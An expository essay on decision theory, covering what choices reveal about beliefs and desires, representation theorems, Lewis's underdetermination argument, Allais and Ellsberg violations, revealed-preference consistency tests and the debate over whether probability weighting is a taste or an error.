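A woman who buys little insurance against illness may think she is unlikely to fall ill, or she may think money will be of little use to her if she does. Anyone who wants to help her needs to know which is true. If the risk is in fact high, an adviser should correct her in the first case, but in the second she may not be making a mistake.

An observer can't tell the two descriptions apart by watching how she responds to news. If a forecast is three times as likely when rain is coming, it triples her odds of rain in both, and they still predict the same choice for every bet. In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a method that can distinguish them, which is to ask people to rank acts while supposing that the states have stipulated probabilities. If she is told to suppose that rain has a probability of 0.5, then under the first description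 she is indifferent between a prize of 100 if it rains and the same prize if it is dry. Under the second she prefers the dry-weather bet, because it is worth 0.5 × 160 = 80 and the rain bet is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40. This method works only if she can set aside her own opinion about the weather, and the observer has to rely on what she says about an imaginary case.

### Beliefs that are not probabilities

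Both descriptions so far use ordinary probabilities and the rule of maximising expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Lyle Zynda dropped both. He pointed out that preferences which fit probabilistic beliefs also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes the expected utility framework.

Zynda multiplies each credence by 9 and adds 1, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10. A credence of 0.6 in rain becomes 6.4, and one of 0.4 in dry weather becomes 4.6. These are not probabilities, because they don't add up to 1, or even to 10, the number for something certain. Zynda changes the decision rule to compensate. For each event, the new rule multiplies the utility of the outcome by the belief number and subtracts the utility once, then adds up the results. The bet worth 100 if it rains and nothing otherwise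 gets 6.4 × 100 − 100 = 540, and a sure 60 gets 10 × 60 − 60 = 540. Every act scores nine times its old expected utility, so the ranking stays the same.

Decision theorists have also proposed rules in which a person's attitude to risk affects how she weights outcomes. In rank-dependent theories, she weights an outcome by first applying a "risk function" to her credence that she will do at least that well. The function may raise or lower that number. Suppose that the belief numbers for rain and dry weather are 0.36 and 0.16, and that the risk function takes square roots. The decision weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, the same as before. This woman is much less confident of rain than the first one, but she is drawn to gambles, and the two effects cancel out.

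The table compares the four descriptions of her.

| Description | Belief number, rain | Belief number, dry | Value of 100 if it rains | Value of a sure 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credences | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 60 |
| Zynda's stretched scale | 6.4 | 4.6 | 540 | 540 |
| Lower confidence with a taste for risk | 0.36 | 0.16 | 60 | 60 |
| Utilities that depend on the weather | 0.75 | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |

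These descriptions may not all be rivals. Zynda suggested that a person's beliefs have only the features that every fitting description shares, and argued that this leaves just an ordering of propositions from less to more likely. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that beliefs have more structure than an ordering captures. People would quickly choose whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. Presumably that is partly because the second pair of credences is much closer together, and an ordering contains no information about distance.

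I find the treatment in *Realism and Representations* more convincing than either.

 

Lengths, too, can be given numbers in more than one way. We usually measure them on a scale where laying two rods end to end adds their numbers, but we could use a scale where it multiplies them. If rods of 3 and 2 metres get the numbers 2³ = 8 and 2² = 4, the combined rod of 5 metres gets 2⁵ = 32, which is 8 × 4. Both scales express the same facts, as long as we rewrite the laws of physics to match, so having a choice of scale doesn't mean that lengths have only an order and no sizes.

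*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* applies the same test to beliefs. One theory rewords another if one fixed formula translates every credence, another translates every utility, and the predicted preferences stay the same. Zynda's scale passes this test because a credence of 0.6 always becomes 6.4. Weather-dependent utilities fail because a utility of 100 becomes 80 in the rain and 160 in dry weather, so no single formula translates them. The rank-dependent description adds an attitude to risk that expected utility theory lacks, and on the usual reading it describes a different psychology. So Zynda's example may be only a change of units, while the last two rows of the table are real alternatives that her choices can't rule out.

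### From a description to a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg's example of a cash machine, which fits the description of a tireless bank teller, shows that a description can fit behaviour without being true. Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who has real beliefs and desires. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain course of action would endanger her, yet he prefers and chooses one that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow, which he no longer has.

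One could reply that such a case is impossible because some law of psychology, or the meaning of "belief" and "desire", ties these states to preference. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this tie is the extra assumption they want their opponents to state, and then ask whether it is an empirical claim.

The boldest claim one could base on a representation theorem is that people's preferences satisfy its axioms and that the resulting probabilities and utilities describe their minds. This conflicts with many experiments on choice and with ordinary experience. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. A more cautious claim is that the numbers are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction predict choices better, and that the rough truths left over, such as that people stake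 more on what they are more confident of, were already common knowledge.

The most cautious claim is that the numbers would describe a person's mind if her preferences satisfied the axioms. No experiment contradicts or supports this, because nobody has met such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. Such people might have none, or they might have unusually strong wills or feel friendship for every sentient being.

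The alternative is to define "credence" and "utility" as the numbers in the theorem, which makes the link true by definition. A person who violates the axioms then has no credences or utilities. It would also be pointless to advise a person who satisfies the axioms to maximise expected utility, because she does so automatically.

This dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define beliefs and desires by the theorem alone. It is less serious for an observer who treats choices as one kind of evidence about beliefs and desires. Several of the theories that predict choices better, such as rank-dependent utility, also explain choices by how likely people think outcomes are and how much they want them. The success of these theories is evidence against one formula for inferring beliefs from choices, and the observer still has to find out which formula is right.

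### Lewis's underdetermination argument

More data about a person may not settle what they believe and desire. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) and later work, the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what Karl does, what he senses, and what he would do if he had sensed something else. The interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires from these facts. Lewis concluded that the facts would fit radically different interpretations, even assuming that Karl, or at least a typical person, updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility.

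Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, reconstructs the argument with numbers. It relies on differences between possible worlds that never show up in what a person senses or does. A donation to a fund that pays out after the donor's death can illustrate it. Karl's credence that he will donate is 0.6, divided among three possible results that he will not live to see:

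| What becomes of the money | Credence, first version | Utility, first version | Credence, second version | Utility, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wasted | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It helps a few people | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| It helps many people | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

In the first version, the utility of donating is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9)/0.6 = 7. In the second, it is (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7)/0.6 = 7. The first Karl hopes to help many people and thinks this is the most likely of the three results, while the second is certain that it won't happen and would like it least. Both value donating at 7, so they make the same choice.

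Imagining that Karl reads a report on how well the fund works would not help an interpreter tell these assignments of credences and utilities apart. The argument groups possibilities together only if Karl has exactly the same experiences and behaves in exactly the same way throughout his life in all of them. Possibilities in which he reads the report are therefore in different groups from those in which he doesn't. Within each group, the interpreter can rearrange the credences and utilities without changing the group's total credence or average utility, so Karl's choices after any experience stay the same.

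Elliott's calculation uses Jeffrey's decision theory, which already leaves credences and utilities partly undetermined, but similar arguments work for causal decision theory and for a wide class of theories like Savage's. Elliott also considers whether it would help to find the physical basis of Karl's beliefs separately from that of his desires. The interpreter could then ask what would happen if the beliefs and desires were recombined. Donating would be worth 6 with the first version's credences and the second version's utilities, and 4.5 with the opposite combination, so the two versions might lead to different choices. But this wouldn't rule out a third Karl, with credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the three results and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. This Karl wants the money wasted and thinks waste is the most likely result, and his beliefs and desires play the same roles as the first Karl's,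 with the results in reverse order.

### Where the options come from

Elliott argues that Lewis's conclusion is compatible with Savage's theorem, which derives a unique probability function from preferences, because the theorem starts from a complete ranking of options and Lewis's interpreter doesn't have one. A person's choice shows at most which of her options she likes best, and the interpreter can't always tell what her options are, since they depend partly on what she thinks she can do. For example, if a commuter thinks the train is cancelled, taking the bus doesn't show that she prefers it to the train.

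To find out how she ranks the options she didn't choose, the interpreter could ask what she would do after different experiences. Suppose she likes the bus best, then the train, then cycling, then driving. To learn that she prefers cycling to driving, he needs an experience from which she learns only that she will either cycle or drive. But she always learns more than that from what she sees and hears. If she sees pickets outside the bus depot and the train station, she may also infer that the roads will be jammed, or that parking will be free, and either belief could change how she ranks driving.

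Economists usually ask more directly what she would choose if cycling and driving were her only options. Elliott thinks this fails as well. In any real situation a person has a huge number of options, including dancing and singing a ballad. Suppose we want to know how she ranks the 83rd and 84th of them. If these were her only options and she didn't know it, she would still think she could take the bus, and we couldn't explain why she stopped taking it. If she did know it, she would believe she was in a very strange world, and we could learn little from her choice there about her preferences in this one.

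Elliott grants that the method is plausible when the restriction is minor. Someone choosing between coffee and a lottery ticket in an experiment doesn't have to revise her picture of the world, so the argument leaves many measurements of preference intact. But it undermines the step from such measurements to a ranking as large as Savage's, which mostly concerns choices she could face only if the world were very different.

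In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021), Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Joseph Halpern try to reduce what the analyst has to assume about how a person sees her options. In their theory, people rank short programs, such as "if the forecast is for rain, take the train; otherwise take the bus", rather than functions from states to outcomes. If a person's ranking satisfies certain axioms, then there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function on which she maximises expected utility. The analyst constructs the states and outcomes along with the beliefs and desires, so he doesn't have to guess in advance how she divides up the world.

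This allows for framing effects. A patient might accept an operation if told that 90 of 100 patients survive but refuse it if told that 10 of 100 die. If the programs express these descriptions as different tests and she hasn't noticed that they are equivalent, the analyst can model her with states in which one holds and the other doesn't. But the analyst's freedom to choose states and outcomes also makes her beliefs harder to identify. He can treat "tea in the rain" and "tea in dry weather" as two outcomes with different utilities, and so again trade credence against utility, as in the weather example. In Savage's framework, separating these outcomes would require her to rank impossible acts, but here she ranks only the programs.

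### Which replies answer which objections

One reply is interpretivism, the view that having certain credences and utilities is nothing more than having preferences that they fit. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", and Zynda accepted this view. It resolves the Holmes case, because someone who still prefers to keep Irene Adler safe can't have Moriarty's beliefs and desires. Zynda's stretched scale is no longer a problem either. But interpretivism implies that there is no difference between the woman who thinks illness unlikely and the one who thinks money would be useless to her if she were ill, if they would make the same choices. That leaves the question unanswered for anyone who wants to know what a person believes.

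Lewis's own theory is less vulnerable to this objection. He identified a belief by the role that a physical state typically plays across people, both in responding to experience and in producing action. Holmes could therefore have Moriarty's beliefs if his brain were in the state that typically plays their role, even though that state leads to untypical behaviour in him. Lewis narrowed the many remaining interpretations by requiring the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. If anything rules out the interpretation on which the donor wants his money wasted, this requirement does.

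Elliott notes that Lewis said little about what the restrictions are and gave little argument that they would be enough. The restrictions seem best suited to excluding bizarre interpretations. A credence of 0.6 in rain and one of 0.75 may both be reasonable, and so may a slight preference for spending money in good weather, so charity gives no reason to favor one of these interpretations over another. Also, if an observer who wants to learn what someone values rules out desires that he finds unreasonable, he will misread a person who really has them.

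Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), propose treating credence as a primitive concept instead of defining it through preference. The concept gets its content from its place in a good theory of rational belief and decision. On this view, someone who is indifferent between all outcomes, such as the Zen monk in one of their examples, can still have credences. Preferences no longer have to settle what someone believes, which answers the cash machine and Holmes cases. The question about 0.6 and 0.75 can also have a true answer when no bet reveals it, though the observer still needs other evidence to find that answer, such as what the person says or how she came by her opinion.

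Meacham and Weisberg make a similar objection to the normative argument that people ought to maximise expected utility because they ought to satisfy the axioms. Suppose that drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he pours it down the sink. He still satisfies every axiom if his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility. The argument shows at most that he should behave like some maximiser, not that he should act on his own beliefs and desires.

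Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) avoids this gap by starting with Jones's credences and utilities, which determine what he ought to prefer. The theory first derives a small set of required preferences from a restricted version of the principle that an act is better if its results are better. It then extends this set through cases in which Jones ought to be indifferent. If he ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, he ought to prefer A to C.

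A coin toss shows how this could work. Act A gives 5 if heads and 2 if tails, and act B gives 1 if heads and 4 if tails. Neither act is better in both cases. But if heads and tails are equally likely, it seems she should be indifferent between B and a third act, C, that gives 4 if heads and 1 if tails. A gives more than C however the coin lands, so she should prefer A to B. A also has a higher expected utility than B, 3.5 against 2.5, but this argument doesn't require taking an average.

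With some natural assumptions, Easwaran recovers all the preferences that expected utility theory requires. He also checks that each extension is consistent with the preferences already in place, whereas the representation theorems assume consistent preferences as axioms. His approach has an advantage over the familiar defence of expected utility, which appeals to long-run results. That defence relies on the law of large numbers, which guarantees nothing about a finite series of choices, and a series that is good overall can include bad choices. Easwaran's theory takes Jones's credences and utilities as given, so it can imply that he should drink the whisky, but it can't be used to infer those credences and utilities from seeing him pour it away.

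## How far human choices satisfy the axioms

An observer can apply Savage's theorem, or von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to a person only if that person's choices obey the theorem's axioms. Many people violate such axioms when given two short sets of choices that the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg published in 1953 and 1961 respectively.

### Allais's lotteries

Allais's problem is easiest to understand as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. A person chooses between gambles A and B, then separately between gambles C and D.

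| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They take the certain million in the first choice, but in the second they accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a much larger prize.

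Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $5 million at 1, and let x be the utility of $1 million. If she maximises expected utility, choosing A over B means that x > 0.1 + 0.89x, so 0.11x > 0.1. Choosing D over C means that 0.1 > 0.11x, and no value of x satisfies both inequalities.

The table also shows which axiom she has broken. A and B give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. If we ignore that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and Savage's P2 both require her to ignore it. Savage chose A and D when he first saw the problem. After laying it out as a table of tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and switched to C.

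The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern with smaller, hypothetical prizes in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They also studied what is now called the common ratio effect. 80% of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference implies that u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). The second implies that 0.25·u(3,000) < 0.2·u(4,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives u(3,000) < 0.8·u(4,000), which contradicts the first.

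One way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than winning nothing when a win was unlikely anyway. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, someone who chooses A and D can still be maximising expected utility. But an observer who splits outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit the theory can make almost any choices fit, so he needs an independent reason to think the chooser feels this regret.

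### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's problem concerns beliefs. Someone will draw one ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but most would also rather bet $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

Since the prize is the same in every bet, an expected utility maximiser who prefers betting on red to betting on black must have P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No single probability function satisfies both inequalities. Her choices break P2 again, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win on yellow.

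Utilities that depend on the state don't explain these choices. Suppose $100 is worth more to her when the ball is red. Her first choice then implies that P(red) times the prize's value after red exceeds P(black) times its value after black. Making both bets win on yellow adds the same amount to each side, so she should still prefer the bet that includes red.

Her choices do fit the rival theory in which a person judges each bet by the least favourable of a set of probability functions. If the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 1/3 on "red or yellow" and 2/3 on "black or yellow". The theory therefore predicts both common choices. Her refusal to bet on black is then no evidence that she thinks black unlikely, since she may simply dislike not knowing the odds.

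### Testing a finite set of choices

Allais and Ellsberg chose their problems to expose violations, so those problems don't measure how consistent people are in general. To measure that, researchers give people many choices and test the whole set for consistency. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the basic result behind these tests in 1967.

Suppose a woman spends $10 on tea and cake in each of two weeks. In the first week tea costs $1 and cake $2, and she buys 2 teas and 4 cakes. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 teas and 2 cakes. Each week, she could have bought the other week's basket for $8. Her first purchase suggests that she prefers the first basket, since she chose it over the second basket and $2 left over, but her second purchase suggests that she prefers the second.

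Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better if and only if it contains no such cycle of any length. This condition is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If any such function fits, so does a continuous one on which each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem guarantees that a utility function exists but doesn't identify it, because many functions can fit the same finite data.

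Few people pass perfectly, so researchers use Afriat's consistency index, which measures how much of each budget we can count before contradictions appear. In the example, the $8 basket stops being an option once we count less than 80% of her $10, so her index is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1.

A shopper can score 1 and still not be maximising expected utility. Suppose she buys claims that each pay $1 in one kind of weather, with $100 to spend each time:

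| Market | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 40 | 20 |
| Second | $1 | $1 | 30 | 70 |

These purchases contain no cycle, because she couldn't have afforded the second bundle in the first market. But if an extra dollar is worth no more to her when she is richer, and its value doesn't depend on the weather, then no single credence in rain fits both purchases. In the first market, rain claims cost twice as much as dry ones and she still buys more of them, so she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second, the claims cost the same and she buys more dry ones, so she must think dry weather at least as likely as rain.

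Federico Echenique and Kota Saito generalised this reasoning in 2015. When someone has divided her budget optimally, her credence in a state, times the utility of one more dollar there, divided by the price of a claim on it, is the same for every state in which she buys claims. We can pair several larger holdings with smaller ones, divide the larger holding's price by the smaller's in each pair, and multiply the ratios together. If each state and each market appears equally often among the larger and the smaller holdings, her credences and the differences between budgets cancel out, and the product can't exceed 1. In the example it is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2. Echenique and Saito proved that a set of purchases fits subjective expected utility, with diminishing or constant returns to money, if and only if no such product exceeds 1.

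### What people score

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, tested Afriat's condition on 1,182 Dutch adults. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide money between two accounts, where each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. Their average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. People with a higher index also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for income and education.

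People's choices are far from random, but most people are not perfectly consistent, and their choices fit expected utility less well. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2023), Echenique, Saito and Taisuke Imai analysed data from three large experiments, including the Dutch one, and found many people whose choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility. In an earlier study with unknown probabilities, *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), they found that most people bought fewer claims on a state when the price rose, as subjective expected utility predicts, but not by the amounts the theory requires. The theory that people use the least favourable probability, which accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, explained no more of their choices.

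A high index also doesn't show that someone has sensible aims. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, averaged above 0.997 on budget tasks, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews proposes penalising models for inconsistency during training, but warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible beliefs and utilities.

### Weaker axioms and weighted probabilities

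If people break independence in a regular way, a theorem with a weaker axiom might fit their choices. Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, takes this approach. It requires people to ignore a shared outcome only if changing that outcome doesn't change the order of the outcomes. In Allais's table, changing the last column from $1 million to nothing moves the shared outcome from the middle of B's outcomes to the bottom of D's, so the weaker axiom allows people to choose A and D.

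The theory lists a gamble's outcomes from best to worst, x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The risk function that transforms the chance of doing at least that well is usually called a weighting function, w, and it rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The value of the gamble is

V = w(p₁)·u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]·u(x₂) + …

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility.

Tversky and Kahneman built this idea into cumulative prospect theory in 1992. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than equal gains. Gains and losses have separate weighting functions, and losses are ranked from the worst upwards. For gains, they estimated that the typical participant had u(x) = x^0.88 and

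w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

This gives w(0.1) = 0.19, w(0.5) = 0.42 and w(0.9) = 0.71, so small chances count for more than their probability and large ones for less.

Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing. The weight of $100 is w(0.1), or 0.19, and the weight of $50 is w(0.5) − w(0.1), or 0.23. Since u(100) is 57.5 and u(50) is 31.3, the gamble has a utility of about 18, the same as $27 for certain, although its average payoff is $30.

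The same weighting function is consistent with choosing A and D in Allais's problem. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1, these choices fit any utility for $1 million between about 0.68 and 0.95.

### How the theory changes the utilities

An observer who switches from expected utility to rank-dependent utility will infer different utilities from the same answers. Suppose a woman tells him which certain amounts she finds exactly as good as various chances of $100. He sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and for rank-dependent utility he uses Tversky and Kahneman's weights:

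| Chance of $100 | Equally good certain amount | Its utility under expected utility | Its utility under rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50% | $42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 90% | $71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Under expected utility, she seems to care little about the first $19 and the last $29, and a great deal about the money in between. Under rank-dependent utility, every dollar is worth the same to her, and her answers look odd only because she doesn't weight outcomes by their probabilities.

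More choices can help the observer tell which of these two formulas she follows. Suppose we offer her an even chance of $42. Under expected utility, the gamble's value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so she should find it as good as some amount between $19 and $42. Under rank-dependent utility, its value is 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.18, so she should find it as good as $18. The observer has to consider both formulas, because the wrong utilities could still fit her first three answers well.

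### Elliott's theorem for irrational agents

Another response to these violations is to keep expected utility but apply it only to simple gambles. *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott 2017) uses a version of Ramsey's method in which every gamble has just two outcomes. If a person's preferences among outcomes and these gambles satisfy the axioms, those preferences determine her credences uniquely and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

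The theorem doesn't require a person's credences to be probabilities. It requires her credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1, but little else. In Elliott's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in P and only 0.25 in "P or Q", although P implies "P or Q". A person can have such credences if she fails to notice the implication.

Elliott considers one axiom less plausible than the rest. It requires the value of a bet on a given proposition to lie the same fraction of the way between the values of its two outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. Suppose someone values a bet on rain at 50 when the outcomes are worth 100 and 0, but at 25 when they are worth 40 and 20. The first value is halfway from the worse outcome to the better one and the second is only a quarter of the way, so the bets imply credences in rain of 0.5 and 0.25. Without the axiom, the theorem gives an interval,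 here from 0.25 to 0.5. Elliott interprets this as the range in which the person's credence is likely to lie, if they come close to maximising expected utility.

This seems a sensible way to treat inconsistent answers, but it assumes that her utilities fully capture her attitude to risk. Elliott notes that Allais's problem can't arise here because it needs a gamble with three outcomes, but the common ratio effect can, since it needs only two. The theorem can fit this effect by assigning her credences that differ from the stated chances. If u(4,000) is 1 and u(3,000) is 0.75, for example, her choices fit credences of 0.7, 0.35 and 0.3 in events whose stated chances are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2. If she believes the stated chances but weights them differently, these credences misrepresent her beliefs.

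### Which theory predicts best

Most tests of these theories used a few dozen or a few hundred gambles, often chosen to distinguish between the theories. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected people's choices for about 13,000 pairs of gambles. They used a computer to search for the curves u and w that best predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, without assuming particular formulas for the curves.

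Prospect theory predicted these choices better than expected utility did. But the most accurate models allowed the value of a gamble to depend on the gamble it was paired with, which neither theory allows. Peterson and colleagues' final model has two utility functions and two weighting functions, and shifts between them according to the features of the pair. It predicted almost as well as a neural network with no theory built in.

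Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) moved further from the classical formula in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning*. They started from a psychological model called BEAST, which has no probability weighting function and assumes that people respond to average payoffs but also imagine a few ways each gamble could turn out. A machine-learning program that used BEAST's components as inputs predicted choices in the large dataset better than neural networks trained on the choices alone.

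This is a reason to doubt that w corresponds to anything stable in the mind. It also makes it harder to infer a person's utilities from the most accurate model. We can't tell from a model with two utility functions which one represents what she wants, and these models describe the choices of groups, whose members may differ.

### Similar patterns without risk

Even if probability weighting predicts choices well, it could reflect either a taste or a mistake. A person may enjoy having a small chance of a large prize, or she may misjudge what that chance is worth.

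In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes. If 10 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery gives a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror pays exactly $2.50, so attitudes to risk can't justify valuing the mirror at any other amount.

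The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, as they did with lotteries. With losses, both patterns reversed. Across these tasks, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and people who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62, including the tasks on loss aversion). Among students with five times the stakes, it was 82% as strong. Oprea concluded that the pattern is largely a mistake people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as a preference.

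In a 2025 comment on Oprea's paper, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu argued that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of participants had valued a better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of $25 below a 10% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

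Data Colada also explains how confused or careless answers could look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually pick more than $2.50 for the mirror with 10 full boxes and less than $22.50 for the one with 90.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, whose error rate fell sharply as they went along. Among those who made no errors, the average mirror valuation still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three quarters of individual deviations. Mirror and lottery valuations also remained correlated.

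These points don't fully answer the objection. When the right answer is near the end of a scale, careless errors mostly go one way, which shifts the average but may leave the median unchanged. People who are careless with mirrors are probably also careless with lotteries, so the correlation doesn't show that they value both in the same way. Oprea could reply that carelessness is how people respond to a hard task, but then we can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern in simpler studies has the same cause.

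Choices between two options are a better test, because random answers push the results towards an even split. Random answers therefore can't explain why 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the certain 3,000 in one choice while 65% chose the less likely 4,000 in another. The results for mirrors conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people choosing between lotteries took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

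The largest test so far, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics. It covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The common ratio effect was robust in risky tasks, but it was much weaker in the risk-free versions when people understood that no risk was involved. This result undermines the inference from mirrors to lotteries, at least for this effect, but it doesn't show that the risky choices were free of error. Bernheim and colleagues also checked whether people understood the facts of each task, but this check missed a substantial share of the clear mistakes in the risk-free tasks.

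### Taste or error

Part of this dispute is about the word "preference". In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that probability weighting is irrational and notes that Kahneman and Tversky thought so too. He still considers it a real feature of preferences, in the economist's sense of what people choose, and thinks that finding it in riskless tasks supports prospect theory. Oprea uses "preference" only for what is good for a person by her own standards. In his reply to Data Colada, he denied that his paper rejects prospect theory and said the question is what the theory describes.

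Whether the weighting is a taste or an error matters to an observer who has to act on someone's behalf. Suppose he can get the woman either a 10% chance of $100, which she finds as good as $19, or $15 for certain. If her weighting is a taste, he should get her the chance. If it is an error, he should use prospect theory to infer her utilities and then apply the true probabilities. Every dollar is worth the same to her, so the chance is worth $10 and he should get her the $15. Wakker credits this kind of correction to a 2001 paper he wrote with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto.

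The observer must decide which part of the formula is the mistake before making the correction. Two theories make a similar separation for complexity. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) adds a term to expected utility for how much a person dislikes, or likes, complicated lotteries. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) gives axioms that separate the value of the prizes from the effect of how the probabilities are divided up. If a person avoids a complicated lottery, an observer using such a theory may be able to infer how much she would give up to avoid it, but not whether she would want someone else to work out its value for her.

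A more direct approach is to ask people about their own violations. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where their lottery choices conflicted with those axioms. Many revised the choices to fit, as Savage had done, which is good evidence that they had made mistakes by their own standards. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against Savage's axiom in 1974, most of those who had violated it in Allais's problem stood by their answers. Replacing the weights with the true probabilities would overrule their considered judgement.

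## Whether human thinking follows probability theory

The choices most people make in Ellsberg's problem fit no single probability function. But choices are only indirect evidence about beliefs, because they also depend on tastes and on mistakes in weighing outcomes. Psychologists have studied beliefs more directly by asking people how likely something is or what they expect to happen. In these studies, people predict many everyday quantities about as well as probability theory allows, but most people break one of the theory's simplest rules when they answer one famous question.

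### What a probabilistic model of the mind claims

A probabilistic model of cognition treats a mental task as a problem of inference under uncertainty, and compares people's answers with the ones that follow from probability theory. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings, and a commuter has seen dark clouds on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. By Bayes's rule, her credence in rain when she sees dark clouds should be

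(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The 0.3 is her *prior*, the credence she had before she saw the clouds. The 0.8 and 0.2 are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of seeing dark clouds if it is going to rain and if it isn't.

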